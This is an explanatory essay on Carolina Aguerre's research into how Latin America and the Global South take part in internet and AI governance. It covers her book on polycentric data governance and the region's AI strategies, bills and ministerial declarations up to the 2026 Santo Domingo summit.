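# Carolina Aguerre on Latin America and the Global South in global AI governance

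## Carolina Aguerre's work and the bodies that set digital rules

Carolina Aguerre is a scholar of internet and AI governance who works in Uruguay and writes mostly about Latin America. Governance here means the laws, technical standards, contracts and voluntary principles that shape how people build and use a technology, whether or not governments write them. Aguerre studies how these rules spread, mainly from rich countries to poorer ones, and how Latin America could gain more say over them.

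Aguerre is associate professor in the Department of Humanities and Communication at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay and honorary co-director of CETYS, a technology and society research centre at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. According to the Internet Governance Forum's short biography, *Aguerre, Carolina*, she was general manager of LACTLD, a regional association of domain-name registries, from 2011 to 2016. Since 2017 she has directed a diploma in internet governance for students and practitioners from Latin America and the Caribbean. She edited her most recent book, a 2024 volume on data governance, with Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn and Jan Aart Scholte.

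On her profile at the Universidad Católica del Uruguay, Aguerre describes her subject as the governance of general-purpose technologies such as the internet and AI, and its tensions with a technological globalization that is "neither homogeneous nor just". She asks how people and institutions adopt norms and technologies that emerge mainly in the North and adapt them locally. To answer this, she looks at technical standards, the organisations that coordinate or make policy, and physical infrastructure. Her approach is more sociological than legal. In comparing a Latin American data law with the European one, a researcher using it would check whether they match, but would also ask who pushed for the match, which ministry or association carried it through, and what changed on the way.

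Norm-setting means making the laws, technical standards and principles that others follow. The Global South means the mostly poorer countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia, which many writers see as having less power over international rules. Some prefer the name "global majority", which *Carolina Inés Aguerre Regusci*, from the International Institute of Communications, also uses. Both labels are crude, because they group together countries such as Brazil and Uruguay, which do not carry the same weight in a negotiation. Aguerre's early work is largely about such differences within the region.

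### From domain names to AI

Aguerre started with the administration of internet addresses. In a 2012 interview with Kweksilber, *Entrevista a Carolina Aguerre*, she traced her interest to 2007, when Hernán Galperin, later her thesis supervisor, wanted to cover internet governance in a course and she had the chance to attend a United Nations forum on it. She was puzzled that countries had built very different organisations to manage their national domains, such as .uy, .ar and .br, even though the internet runs on the same protocols everywhere. A committee with members from government, business and civil society was in charge of Brazil's domain, while Argentina's had been managed within the foreign ministry until a couple of months before the interview. She provisionally explained these differences by each country's history of technology and media policy, which created the conditions for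 its domain registry to develop in a particular way.

LACTLD (Latin American and Caribbean Top Level Domains) brings those national registries together. The registries keep control of their own domains, and the association trains their staff, compares their policies and follows international meetings on their behalf. Aguerre spent the years around her doctorate, which she finished in 2015, working for the kind of organisation she was studying.

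*Internet Policy Formation in Latin America* (Aguerre and Galperin, 2015) treats internet governance as a question of power. Researchers in a few developed countries built the early internet, and its governance began as a set of engineering decisions. The basic design was settled by the time other countries joined. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain-name system, added to the imbalance because it was a Californian non-profit under contract to the US Department of Commerce. Aguerre and Galperin argue that developing countries would stay largely passive as long as everyone treated governance as a technical matter.

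Aguerre and Galperin distinguish three levels of governance. The technical level is the daily running of addresses and domains. The institutional level consists of the national bodies where interested parties meet and agree on a position. At the systemic level, countries try to change the international rules. The two argue that a country that neglects the institutional level will struggle at the systemic one. Their model is Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, in place since 1995 and a standard example of multistakeholder governance, meaning rule-making shared by governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society.

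Brazil is also the region's largest country and market, so its influence might owe more to size than to its committee. Mexico and Argentina provide limited evidence against this. Mexico has Latin America's second-largest economy, and Argentina was a regional leader in internet infrastructure, yet Aguerre and Galperin found that Argentina's presence in global debates fell short of its level of adoption, and that Mexico was in a somewhat similar position. Neither a big economy nor good infrastructure seems to have been enough. But the new national bodies in Argentina, Mexico and Costa Rica were only one to three years old, too young to show whether copying Brazil's institutions would bring similar influence.

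In 2014, the United States announced that it would hand over its supervision of certain core internet functions. In LACNIC's *Carolina Aguerre (LACTLD): "We are Faced with an Historic Opportunity"* (2014), Aguerre called this a "historic opportunity" but said the change would not amount to much unless people had the motivation, institutional support and resources to take part. In the 2012 interview, she doubted that ICANN's model could last another decade. ICANN still coordinates the domain-name system, though its contract with the US government ended in 2016. Her accompanying prediction, that states would become more central, has held up better.

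The diploma follows from this diagnosis. In *La relevancia de la educación en Gobernanza de Internet en la región*, a set of slides from a Mexican conference, Aguerre (2021) listed the gaps it was meant to fill: too few people who understood the politics and practice of internet governance, a lack of accredited academic programmes, and weak capacity to raise the region's own problems in national and international meetings. By then the course had reached its fourth edition, and its syllabus included AI.

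Her AI work developed in the same setting. In 2020 CETYS, Facebook and the Inter-American Development Bank launched GuIA.ai, a research project on AI ethics in Latin America and the Caribbean. It brought together 19 researchers and produced eight articles and a handbook. In *Promoting AI ethics research in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Andrade (2020) wrote that Facebook joined because the overwhelming majority of published AI ethics guidelines came from the United States and the European Union. The project's funding shows the same imbalance, since part of it came from a Californian company. *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina y el Caribe. Ética, gobernanza y políticas* (Aguerre, Amunategui et al., 2020), a book edited by Aguerre, examines the region's AI policies. In the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, she asks what part women play in designing the region's AI systems and collecting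 data for them.

The step from domain names to AI is natural, but the two differ in who owns the technology. Aguerre stressed in 2014 that the internet's open design let people create new applications without asking anyone's permission, because the network had no owner. A leading AI model usually belongs to a company that trains it, runs it on its own or rented servers and can change the terms of access. Models that anyone can download reduce this control, though running them still takes hardware. Taking part in governance bodies may therefore bring less influence over AI than it did over the internet.

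### What the international bodies can decide

Aguerre has served on three international bodies that deal with digital rules, none of which can compel a government or a company to act.

The oldest of these bodies is the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting open to governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society. It came out of a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Its mandate, as given in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, is to discuss public policy, help other international bodies communicate and take up issues that none of them covers. The forum deliberately has no decision-making power. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* recounts that negotiators kept it separate from proposals for an oversight body and made it explicitly non-binding. Aguerre told Kweksilber that the forum produces recommendations and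 good practices, but that they have no concrete effect on the course of the internet.

In 2012, Aguerre joined the Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group alongside 55 others, as one of eight members from the academic and technical community. According to the forum's *About the MAG*, the group's task is limited to advising the UN Secretary-General on the programme and schedule of the meetings. This power is modest, but it matters because the forum's only output is discussion, and the group helps decide which problems are discussed.

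By the forum's second or third year, Aguerre recalled in the interview, some governments outside the centre of power and some civil society groups had begun to see it as a way of keeping up the appearance of participation while others made the decisions elsewhere. In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a model closer to that of the UN, in which states would speak for their countries. Both models have drawbacks for smaller countries. A multistakeholder meeting is open to everyone, but well-funded companies and governments find it easier to attend and prepare. An intergovernmental body gives poorer states a formal voice, but their citizens have to rely on their governments to speak for them. Aguerre said she is interested in the countries that have the least capacity to influence these processes and still want some autonomy.

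CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that the UN General Assembly has made the forum permanent, after temporary mandates renewed in 2010 and 2015. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to the ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Permanent status does not give the forum authority over AI companies. The next meeting runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 in Nairobi, and its theme includes "the Age of Intelligence", as APC (2026) notes.

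In 2020 Aguerre was a member of the expert group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Governments then negotiated the text, and UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021. A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty. States do not ratify it and no court can fine them for ignoring it, but they are expected to apply it and report on what they have done. Its influence depends on officials using it, for example when they need wording for a national strategy. UNESCO also offers a method for countries to assess their own readiness for AI, and Aguerre carried out Uruguay's assessment in 2024.

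The third body, the Global Partnership on AI, began in June 2020 as a French and Canadian initiative, with a secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. Aguerre was a member from 2020 to 2022, according to Programa FRIDA, a regional internet fund. The partnership's expert working groups wrote reports and tried out projects, but it had no power to regulate. Its membership was also much narrower than UNESCO's, and Mexico was the only Latin American country among its fifteen founding members. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work, so its expertise now goes to an organisation in which most Latin American countries are not full members.

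### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The rules and products that Latin American governments find hardest to avoid come from three powers, each with its own means of influence.

The European Union relies on binding law. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. The duties take effect in stages. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act covers foreign firms that sell AI systems in the EU, so a developer in Montevideo with European customers must follow it even though Uruguay had no vote on it.

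The United States exerts influence mainly through its companies, whose models and cloud services much of the world already uses. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with the stated aim of global technological dominance, and launched a programme to export "full-stack" AI packages, which include everything from chips to applications. Buyers of a full package also take on its technical standards and contract terms.

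China published its own plan for global AI governance the same month. It presents AI as a public good and promises developing countries shared infrastructure, knowledge transfer and a larger role for the UN. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, compares the American and Chinese plans in Americas Quarterly's *Latin America's Opportunity in the AI Race*. He warns that a country that adopted the Chinese model wholesale might only trade one form of dependence for another. He recommends "digital non-alignment", in which Latin American countries deal with both powers and negotiate together where they can. His comparison covers what the two governments announced in 2025, which may differ from what China delivers and on what terms.

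Levy Yeyati worries about digital dependency, which is reliance on foreign-controlled chips, cloud services, models or rules that is hard to end. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes this dependency in Latin America, where organisations outside the region develop, host and govern systems that make consequential decisions about its people. It also cites a projection that AI will contribute 5.4% of the region's GDP by 2030, compared with 14.5% in North America. The opposite aim is digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or community to decide how its data, infrastructure and technology are used.

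In practice, the two are mixed. Levy Yeyati gives the example of LatamGPT, a language-model project led by a Chilean research centre. Regional institutions control its training data, evaluation and plans, while its infrastructure draws on Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei. Spreading the work across rival suppliers makes it harder for any one to dictate terms, but the project still needs foreign suppliers.

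Governments in the Global South have been writing their own AI policies, but most have no legal force. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 78% of the responsible-AI frameworks it recorded in the Global South were non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Between its 2024 and 2026 editions, it counted 76 cases in which protections became more enforceable, only nine of which were in the South. These figures don't measure enforcement, and a binding law that no agency enforces may protect people no better than a good guideline. Still, they fit Aguerre's account of how norms travel. Adopting principles from UNESCO and similar bodies costs much less than funding a regulator with the staff and legal powers to act on them.

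## Her 2024 book on data governance with many centres of authority

Governments pass data protection laws, engineers agree on protocols, companies write terms of service, and trade negotiators decide when data may cross a border. In *Global digital data governance*, Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte (2024) call this polycentric governance, meaning governance by many partly independent centres of authority, at several levels, with no single one in charge.

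Polycentric governance is about how multiple institutions relate to one another, and a single ministry or firm can be one of them. It is easy to confuse with multistakeholder governance, which takes place inside one institution, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

The book is a collection whose three editors wrote the introduction and conclusion together. Aguerre and Campbell-Verduyn each also wrote a chapter of their own, and other scholars wrote the remaining ten. Aguerre recalled in a May 2024 interview, the Rudolf Agricola School's *A polycentric approach makes it more challenging for regimes to control the global internet* (2024), that Scholte had suggested using polycentric theory.

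### What the editors take from the Ostroms

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1951 that cooperation breaks down when a single centre tries to direct everyone, as in a command economy. Polanyi kept the idea general and did not explain who holds power in a system without a centre.

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, American political economists, turned polycentricity into a way of studying government. From the 1960s they studied local government, and the school that grew up around them went on to study forests, water and the environment. They called an arrangement polycentric when it had several decision-making centres, each autonomous in law or in practice. Aguerre and colleagues keep this as their minimum definition, but they criticize the Ostroms for explaining outcomes almost entirely by what the participants wanted and did. Such an approach would identify the regulators, firms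 and standards groups that deal with data and examine how they adjust to one another, but it would do little to explain why so many of them adjust in the same direction.

The editors therefore prefer a newer version of the theory, which Scholte and others call "ordered chaos". The chaos comes from the many bodies that make rules, including formal rules like statutes and informal ones like professional habits. The order comes from shared norms, everyday practices and deeper structures such as capitalism. At a preview of the book, transcribed by IGF (2022), Scholte described internet governance as a mix of unity and fragmentation.

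This addition gives the theory one of its few firm predictions. Aguerre and colleagues expect most rules about digital data to fit with and support the accumulation of profit. A series of laws that cut deeply into data companies' business would be evidence against this prediction.

Aguerre's own chapter applies the theory to cross-border data flows. The United States has treated these flows as a trade matter, which would put them under the World Trade Organization. The European Union prefers to keep privacy out of trade agreements and deal with it under its own data protection law, and its Court of Justice restricted transfers to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020. Other governments and UN bodies see the same flows as a question of human rights or development. Each claim has some basis, and nobody has the authority to choose between them. Aguerre attributes this dispute more to the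 nature of data than to the organisations, because data has many uses and the right regulator depends on the use.

Her chapter also gives an example of one centre acting before the others. Around 2012 Google began developing QUIC, a protocol that reduces delay in internet traffic. When Google brought it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, a few years later, users of its Chrome browser around the world were already running it. The task force's engineers improved the protocol and made it a standard. Anyone may propose a standard to the task force, but very few can propose one that already runs on a large part of the world's computers.

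The editors say that calling data governance polycentric does not mean endorsing polycentric governance, and that the concept can be used to criticise existing arrangements. They make modest recommendations, rejecting one-size-fits-all rules and asking that countries have room for different policies. Aguerre went further in the interview, where she said "we favor a polycentric approach". That claim needs its own argument, because the fact that many bodies govern data today does not show that they should.

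The framework's breadth is a problem too. Aguerre and colleagues count laws, routines, a common professional language and even dress codes as signs of order, so it is hard to think of a policy field that would not fit. They present polycentrism as a set of perspectives that helps lawyers, engineers and anthropologists exchange ideas, rather than as a single theory, so its value depends on what the individual chapters find by using it.

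### A census in the favelas of Rio

The chapter closest to Aguerre's concerns is by Isabel Rocha de Siqueira and Laís Ramalho, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. They start from the UN's 2030 Agenda, which sets 17 sustainable development goals and measures progress toward them with 232 indicators. Local data goes up to the UN through national statistics offices, while methods and training are passed down. The system is nominally polycentric because many bodies take part.

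Complexo da Maré is a group of 16 favelas in the north of Rio. Two local organisations, Redes da Maré and Observatório de Favelas, concluded that Brazil's national census undercounted favelas. The official maps did not match the streets, and the reputation of favelas as places of violence and squalor distorted the survey. Since 2011 the two organisations have run their own census of the area's layout, economy and population, hoping to give public policy a better basis.

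A second group in Maré, data_labe, mostly reworks official figures from the residents' point of view. For one article, it compared rates of violence with rates of psychiatric hospitalisation and added the stories of families who had lost young black men. The comparison suggests a link but doesn't establish a cause. The group also noticed that the national household survey had no category for fathers living with their children, so the survey's categories built an assumption about who raises children into the statistics.

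Several centres thus produce data about Maré, but their data does not carry equal weight. The national statistics institute's figures are official from the start, whereas residents have to persuade officials to accept theirs. Rocha de Siqueira and Ramalho cite Jonathan Cinnamon's research on South Africa, where activists gathered careful data on public services and most governments responded by attacking the data. Data that citizens collect also seldom fits the UN's indicators without further work. Being counted carries risks too. Rocha de Siqueira and Ramalho note that censuses and land maps helped to dispossess Palestinians.

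They conclude that a polycentric system offers an opportunity to learn but does not guarantee it. If official bodies take nothing from local ones, the system remains a hierarchy however many centres it has. The chapter explains the purpose of the Maré census better than its effects, so it remains unclear how far a new source of data becomes a new source of authority.

### Platforms, the "data map" and state control

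In the May 2024 interview, Aguerre said that parts of the world are barely represented on the "data map", and that data produced by citizens should count alongside what companies and governments collect. Her remark covers two situations, since official statistics may record a favela badly while foreign platforms record its residents every day through their phones. Collecting more data would help fill the gap in official statistics, but it would not let residents use the data that companies already hold.

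A few companies, mostly American, hold much of that data. According to Aguerre, Google had 85% of the search market at the end of 2022, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 65% of the cloud infrastructure market at the beginning of 2023. Searchlab's *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026), using figures from the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter, puts Google at 91.05% of searches worldwide in October 2026. Google's share has not necessarily grown, because Aguerre's 85% may well have been a desktop figure. Search Engine Journal, also drawing on StatCounter, puts Google at about nine in ten searches overall but only around 82% on desktop computers.

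Search shares also leave out chatbots. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI figures cited by Searchlab. Some questions that people once typed into Google now go to another American company, which divides the market among more companies without giving Latin America a larger share. The cloud figure matters more for AI, because most organisations that want to run a large model have to rent the machines.

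Aguerre told the Rudolf Agricola School that many centres of authority make it harder for regimes such as China's and Russia's to control the global internet. Her chapter contains some evidence for this. The Russian government has tightened its restrictions on data flows since 2013, and again since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet it has not managed to stop all traffic across its borders. Firms abroad can ignore its orders, and people in Russia use encryption to get round them.

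Having many centres of authority seems to protect the internet as a whole better than it protects the people living under any one of them. A state that fails to seal off its network can still decide what most of its citizens see, as China does. Aguerre's chapter also mentions Chinese work on new internet protocols that would give governments more control, and it describes the rise of cloud computing as a clear case of centralisation.

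They can also get in the way of democratic regulators. Aguerre's example of a company moving faster than the law was Clearview AI, which scrapes images of faces from the internet and sells identification services to police forces. Elsewhere in the book, Wenlong Li and Dan Yang examine seven investigations of Clearview by European data protection authorities in 2021 and 2022. They judge the authorities' procedures for working together inadequate for a company that operates across borders.

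Aguerre conceded part of this. She said more central control might in theory be necessary if the internet became an uncontrollable space of cyberattacks and disinformation, but putting everything under a single centre seemed impossible to her. Central control could increase considerably without going that far. In 2021 the UN's trade and development body proposed a new institution for global data governance, and Aguerre's chapter treats the proposal as a call for centralisation. But an institution with a narrow task and no power to overrule national regulators would be closer to one more centre among many.

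### Whether many centres give weaker regions a voice

Many centres of authority also mean many meetings, and a rich government or a large company can send people to all of them and take a question to whichever one suits it. A small country has to choose which to attend, and others may settle the matter somewhere else. On this view, spreading authority could leave Latin America with less say than it would have in a single UN body where each state had a vote.

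indicelatam.cl's *Governance*, part of a 2025 index of AI in 19 Latin American and Caribbean countries, reports that the region takes only a limited part in two committees that write technical standards at the International Organization for Standardization, SC 42 on AI and SC 27 on information security. The organisation's standards are voluntary, but they gain force when large buyers demand them or legislators refer to them. Countries that stayed away may then have to adopt rules written for other countries' infrastructure. The committees are open to national standards bodies, so the region's limited participation probably has more to do with money, staff and priorities at home than with being excluded.

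In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, Sequera Buzarquis reports that organisers kept civil society groups out of the negotiations at the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. She adds that the summits' declarations did not bind states, and that speakers in India often invoked the "Global South" as though its very different countries held one position. This is a participant's account, from a group with an interest in being admitted. It concerns civil society and does not show that Southern governments were excluded, and India was itself the host. If her account is right, moving a summit to the South put a Southern country in the chair but did less to change who could take part.

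Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, give a more hopeful picture. The three Cambridge researchers dispute the usual story of a contest between the United States, China and the European Union. They analysed 327 policy documents and press releases on AI, dated 2015 to 2024, from the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Pacific economic forum APEC, and the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model to help with the first round of coding, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand.

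All four organisations shared ten priorities, including education, work, gender equality and climate, but pursued them by different means. To deal with biased AI systems, for instance, APEC favours sandboxes, which are trials supervised by a regulator. ASEAN asks organisations that deploy AI to build in safeguards, and the G20 calls for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call such measures functionally equivalent because they think different tools can achieve the same result.

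Policy documents can show that organisations share an aim, but not that a voluntary guideline protects people as well as a law backed by fines. Sequera Buzarquis worries about sandboxes, which Paraguay's technology ministry recommended trying before the country passed any AI rules. She cites research by Lucía Camacho, who found human rights almost absent from the sandboxes she studied in Latin America and Europe.

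The Cambridge evidence shows how regional organisations position themselves, but it does not yet include a case in which one of them made a great power change its rules. ASEAN works with the United States, China and India at the same time without committing exclusively to any of them. The African Union insists on control over African data and wants to help write global rules, but admits that it cannot yet enforce its own. Turobov and colleagues conclude that a region can gain influence by hosting the discussion even if it does not lead in the technology.

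The study is of limited help for Latin America because none of the four organisations is Latin American. Turobov and colleagues describe seven Latin American countries as members of APEC, but only Chile, Mexico and Peru are. The region's best opportunity among the four has been the G20, which Argentina chaired in 2018 and Brazil in 2024. Turobov and colleagues also accept much of the objection. They call Western-led AI governance "exclusionary by design" and quote an ASEAN document according to which 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, are missing from the major AI governance initiatives. Their examples suggest that a weaker region does better with many centres of authority if one of them is its own.

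In a part of the book's conclusion headed "Spotlighting Power", Aguerre and her co-editors write that dominance and subordination persist in polycentric governance even without a central regulator, and that some actors, norms and practices count for more than others. They draw on several chapters, including Daivi Rodima-Taylor's, which finds that the spread of platforms in Africa deepens the subordination of the Global South while also provoking local campaigns for data rights. Campbell-Verduyn finds that blockchain projects designed to disperse power have concentrated it again.

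They also question the old assumption, which they trace to Polanyi, that decentralised rule is more democratic. They point out that today's centres of authority include authoritarian governments, and that liberal governments often bypass democratic procedure when they make digital rules. They leave this problem to future research. Their account explains how Latin America can belong to a system with many centres and still have little influence over it, but it does not show how a small country should decide which centres to send its few experts to. Aguerre came closer to an answer in 2025, when she called for the region's countries to bargain together.

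## How Latin American AI policy moved from strategies to regional declarations

Countries need shared positions to bargain together, but for years each Latin American government wrote its own AI policy. Aguerre's October 2024 post "Strategies, norms, cooperation", on a law blog at the Belgian university KU Leuven, describes how this had begun to change and distinguishes three approaches. Governments started with national strategies, which set out a vision and a role for the country in the world. Legislators then drafted bills that sort AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. More recently, ministers have met and adopted regional declarations, such as the one from Cartagena in August 2024.

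National policymaking and regional declarations overlapped. Peru passed an AI law in July 2023, three months before ministers adopted their first regional declaration, and Brazil, Uruguay and Colombia all published new strategies after the declaration.

### National strategies and why several lapsed

Mexico's government produced the region's first AI strategy in 2018. Colombia and Argentina followed in 2019, Uruguay in 2020, and Chile, Peru and Brazil in 2021. Pomares (2025) gives these dates in *AI Governance in Latin America* and cites Aguerre's post for the judgement that several of the strategies were largely aspirational. Few of them led to concrete plans.

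The Mexican and Argentine governments finished their strategies shortly before leaving office, and neither strategy ever came into force. A new government in Colombia had other priorities. Peru's strategy for 2021 to 2026 remained a proposal, though the OECD lists a new Peruvian one for 2026 to 2030. All of these documents came from the executive, so the next president could drop them without asking congress.

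Chile and Uruguay kept their strategies after a change of government, though they adjusted them. Pomares suggests that long and varied consultations may have helped, since they gave people outside government a reason to defend the policy. That is plausible, but two countries are a small sample. Both also have fairly stable public institutions, which could explain the consultations as well as the continuity.

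The Inter-American Development Bank, the regional development bank CAF and UNESCO also worked with governments on AI policy during this phase, so the strategies are a good example of the exchange of norms that Aguerre studies.

Pomares gives a budget of US$4 billion over four years for Brazil's second AI strategy, from July 2024, and US$110 million over five years for Colombia's. Per year, Brazil's budget is about 45 times as large, while its economy is only about five times the size of Colombia's. A shared regional policy would have to suit both countries.

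### Uruguay's readiness assessment

Aguerre was UNESCO's consultant for Uruguay's readiness assessment in 2024. The assessment examines how well prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. The assessor gathers statistics and answers to set questions under five headings: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. The resulting report includes recommendations, which the government does not have to follow.

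Uruguay was already rewriting its AI strategy. The 2020 version focused heavily on AI in the public sector, and in 2023 parliament told AGESIC, the e-government agency, to prepare one that also covered the private sector. The government presented the new strategy, which covers 2024 to 2030, in December 2024. The wider scope therefore came from parliament's instruction, which preceded Aguerre's assessment. The assessment could still have influenced the details, but so could the consultations, and their effects would be hard to separate.

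The new strategy's timing was also risky because Uruguay changed presidents in March 2025, and Mexico and Argentina had lost strategies completed at the same point in the political cycle.

By mid-2026, at least 14 countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean had completed the assessment, according to Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026). The count draws on an index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group based in Washington. Eight of the 14 published their reports after April 2025, including Peru, Colombia, Cuba and Jamaica. Because all the participants answered the same questions, their governments could compare gaps and look for problems to tackle together.

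A completed assessment reveals little about how a government uses AI. Uruguay has the highest index score among the region's countries that Globethics cites, yet the index's evaluators raised concerns about facial recognition there. Argentina comes second, although its government has encouraged a lack of regulation to attract investors.

### Peru's law and the Brazilian and Chilean bills

Peru's 2023 law was the first AI law in the region. It promotes AI for economic and social development and calls for ethical, transparent and responsible use. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) agrees with civil society groups that the law is merely declarative because it contains no concrete measures to reach its goal. Peru updated the law in 2025, and El Salvador enacted its own AI law the same year.

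Levy Daniel expected most of the region's other bills to fail. Many are vague, do not define AI clearly, or leave the executive to decide when the rules apply. A Costa Rican bill, which its sponsors had ChatGPT write in full, requires developers to reduce bias and audit their algorithms but gives no further steps. Levy Daniel is a research associate at CETYS, the centre Aguerre co-directs, so her broad agreement with Aguerre is not independent confirmation.

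Brazil's bill is much more developed. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after three years of debate with companies, academics and civil society, and sent it to the lower house. One section covers safety, through documentation and testing, and another sets out a method for assessing an algorithm's impact. Well-known musicians and artists joined the debate over its intellectual property clauses, which brought the bill public attention that AI bills seldom get.

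Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024. Like Brazil's, it places heavier duties on riskier systems, and it adds supervised trials and help for small firms. The bill did not become law by the end of 2025, though Pomares had thought it could. It was still under consideration when Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* summarised an analysis by the International Bar Association. The association's *Artificial intelligence* likewise describes Brazil's text as draft legislation.

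The two most developed proposals had spent well over a year in congress while Peru passed much less detailed laws. One reason is that detailed duties give companies something to oppose. Pomares also points to fragmented and polarised congresses, and parliamentary debates that the executive neither starts nor supports.

### Leverage or borrowed law

Most of these bills draw on European law. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America* finds a strong preference among them for risk-based rules that apply before a system reaches the market. This is an instance of the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. The effect can work through trade, as when a Uruguayan company follows the AI Act because it wants European customers. These bills, though, are mostly the result of legislators copying the Act because it offers a ready model, whether or not companies in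 their country sell to Europe.

A small country can gain some leverage by copying European rules. A foreign company that has already documented its system for European regulators can give a Chilean regulator much the same file, and it can hardly argue that the requirement is impossible to meet. If several neighbouring countries adopt similar rules, a company that ignores those rules risks losing a much larger market than any one country could offer.

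Data protection is the precedent for following European rules. Patricia Silberman, an officer of the International Bar Association's Latin American forum, notes that the region's data laws resemble Europe's more than America's. But governments had a stronger reason to copy Europe's data laws, because doing so can bring a benefit that the AI Act doesn't match. When the EU judges a country's data law adequate, personal data can flow there from Europe without extra safeguards. Argentina and Uruguay have both had this status for more than a decade.

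Pomares argues that Latin America cannot simply transplant the European approach because it lacks the EU's "institutional density". In Europe, the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, national authorities check products on the market, standards bodies turn legal duties into technical specifications, and courts settle disputes. A Latin American congress can copy the duties quickly, but building the offices that enforce them would take years and a steady budget. Without those offices, governments also lose their leverage over companies, which have no reason to prepare documentation if no regulator will request it.

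Her second objection is that the European framework is less relevant to Latin America because the region mostly adopts AI and builds applications rather than foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath those applications. This objection is weaker, because many of the AI Act's duties concern particular uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and apply to the organisations that deploy a system as well as to its makers. Those parts might be the most useful to the region.

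Some critics think Latin America should not copy the European model even where it works. Levy Daniel cites the digital rights group Access Now, which objects that a risk-based law tolerates some risk to human rights if companies meet certain requirements. She would prefer Latin American governments to base regulation on rights and require human rights impact assessments.

Brazil's bill suggests that legislators can borrow a foreign law and still adapt it. It follows the AI Act in outline, but legislators spent three years arguing over what to change. Levy Daniel found that the safety requirements in the other bills were generic and varied from country to country, which undermines the argument that similar laws would create a larger market. The Brussels Effect could give Latin America leverage, but only if legislators copy the same provisions and fund regulators, and few of them have done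 either.

### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

The OECD once found that national governments in Latin America and the Caribbean had no shared strategies or commitments on AI. These governments have since issued so many declarations that even specialists confuse one with another.

| Date | Place | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Montevideo | Researchers at the Khipu meeting | A call for responsible AI |
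| October 2023 | Santiago | Ministers and senior officials | The start of the ministerial process |
| August 2024 | Cartagena | Ministers and senior officials from 17 countries | A declaration on governance, AI ecosystems and education |
| October 2024 | Montevideo | Ministers, senior officials and experts from 20 countries | A roadmap for 2024–2025 |
| June 2026 | Santo Domingo | Delegations from more than 20 countries | A roadmap for 2026–2027 and a permanent working group |

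The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) opens in the name of the ministers and senior officials who met in Santiago on 23 and 24 October. Pomares mistakenly attributes it to participants in Khipu, a Latin American machine-learning meeting, who issued their own statement in Montevideo. The mistake is easy to make because the Khipu statement and the ministers' 2024 declaration are both called the Montevideo Declaration. It matters because the ministers were making promises for their governments, which the researchers could not do.

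The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) lists 17 participants, including Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, Guyana and Curaçao, but not Mexico.

IAPP's *AI regulation in Latin America* records that delegates at the Santiago summit proposed a regional intergovernmental council on AI. The summit produced a working group instead, according to the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). In Montevideo, the governments agreed to hold a summit every year, but the next one took place 20 months later.

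The Santo Domingo summit took place on 25 and 26 June 2026. The OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation. Countries have 12 months to work on five areas: governance and regulation, talent and work, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. The promised results include a group of specialists on disinformation and AI, a guide for responding quickly to disinformation incidents, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The working group became permanent, and the governments again promised to meet every year.

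Most of these results are easy to produce and uncontroversial. A course or guide can help an official in a small ministry, but no government has to change a law to produce one. The data standard could do more because common formats would let countries combine their data, but they would have to adopt the standard once the working group has written it.

Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic who helps run Khipu, welcomed the agreement but noted that it does not contain the word "sovereignty". Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, said the number of documents mattered less than how many countries turned them into public policy. Both spoke to SciDev.Net for *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). It is too early to judge the new roadmap by Burbano's test, but the first one has completed its full term,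 and the OECD credits it in its summary only with "progress in developing regional instruments".

Before the Santo Domingo summit, Levy Daniel had pointed out that nothing makes a government keep to a declaration, and that a new administration can disregard what its predecessor signed. Regional agreements are therefore as fragile as the early national strategies, and they also need several governments to stay committed at the same time.

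### What the region took to the United Nations

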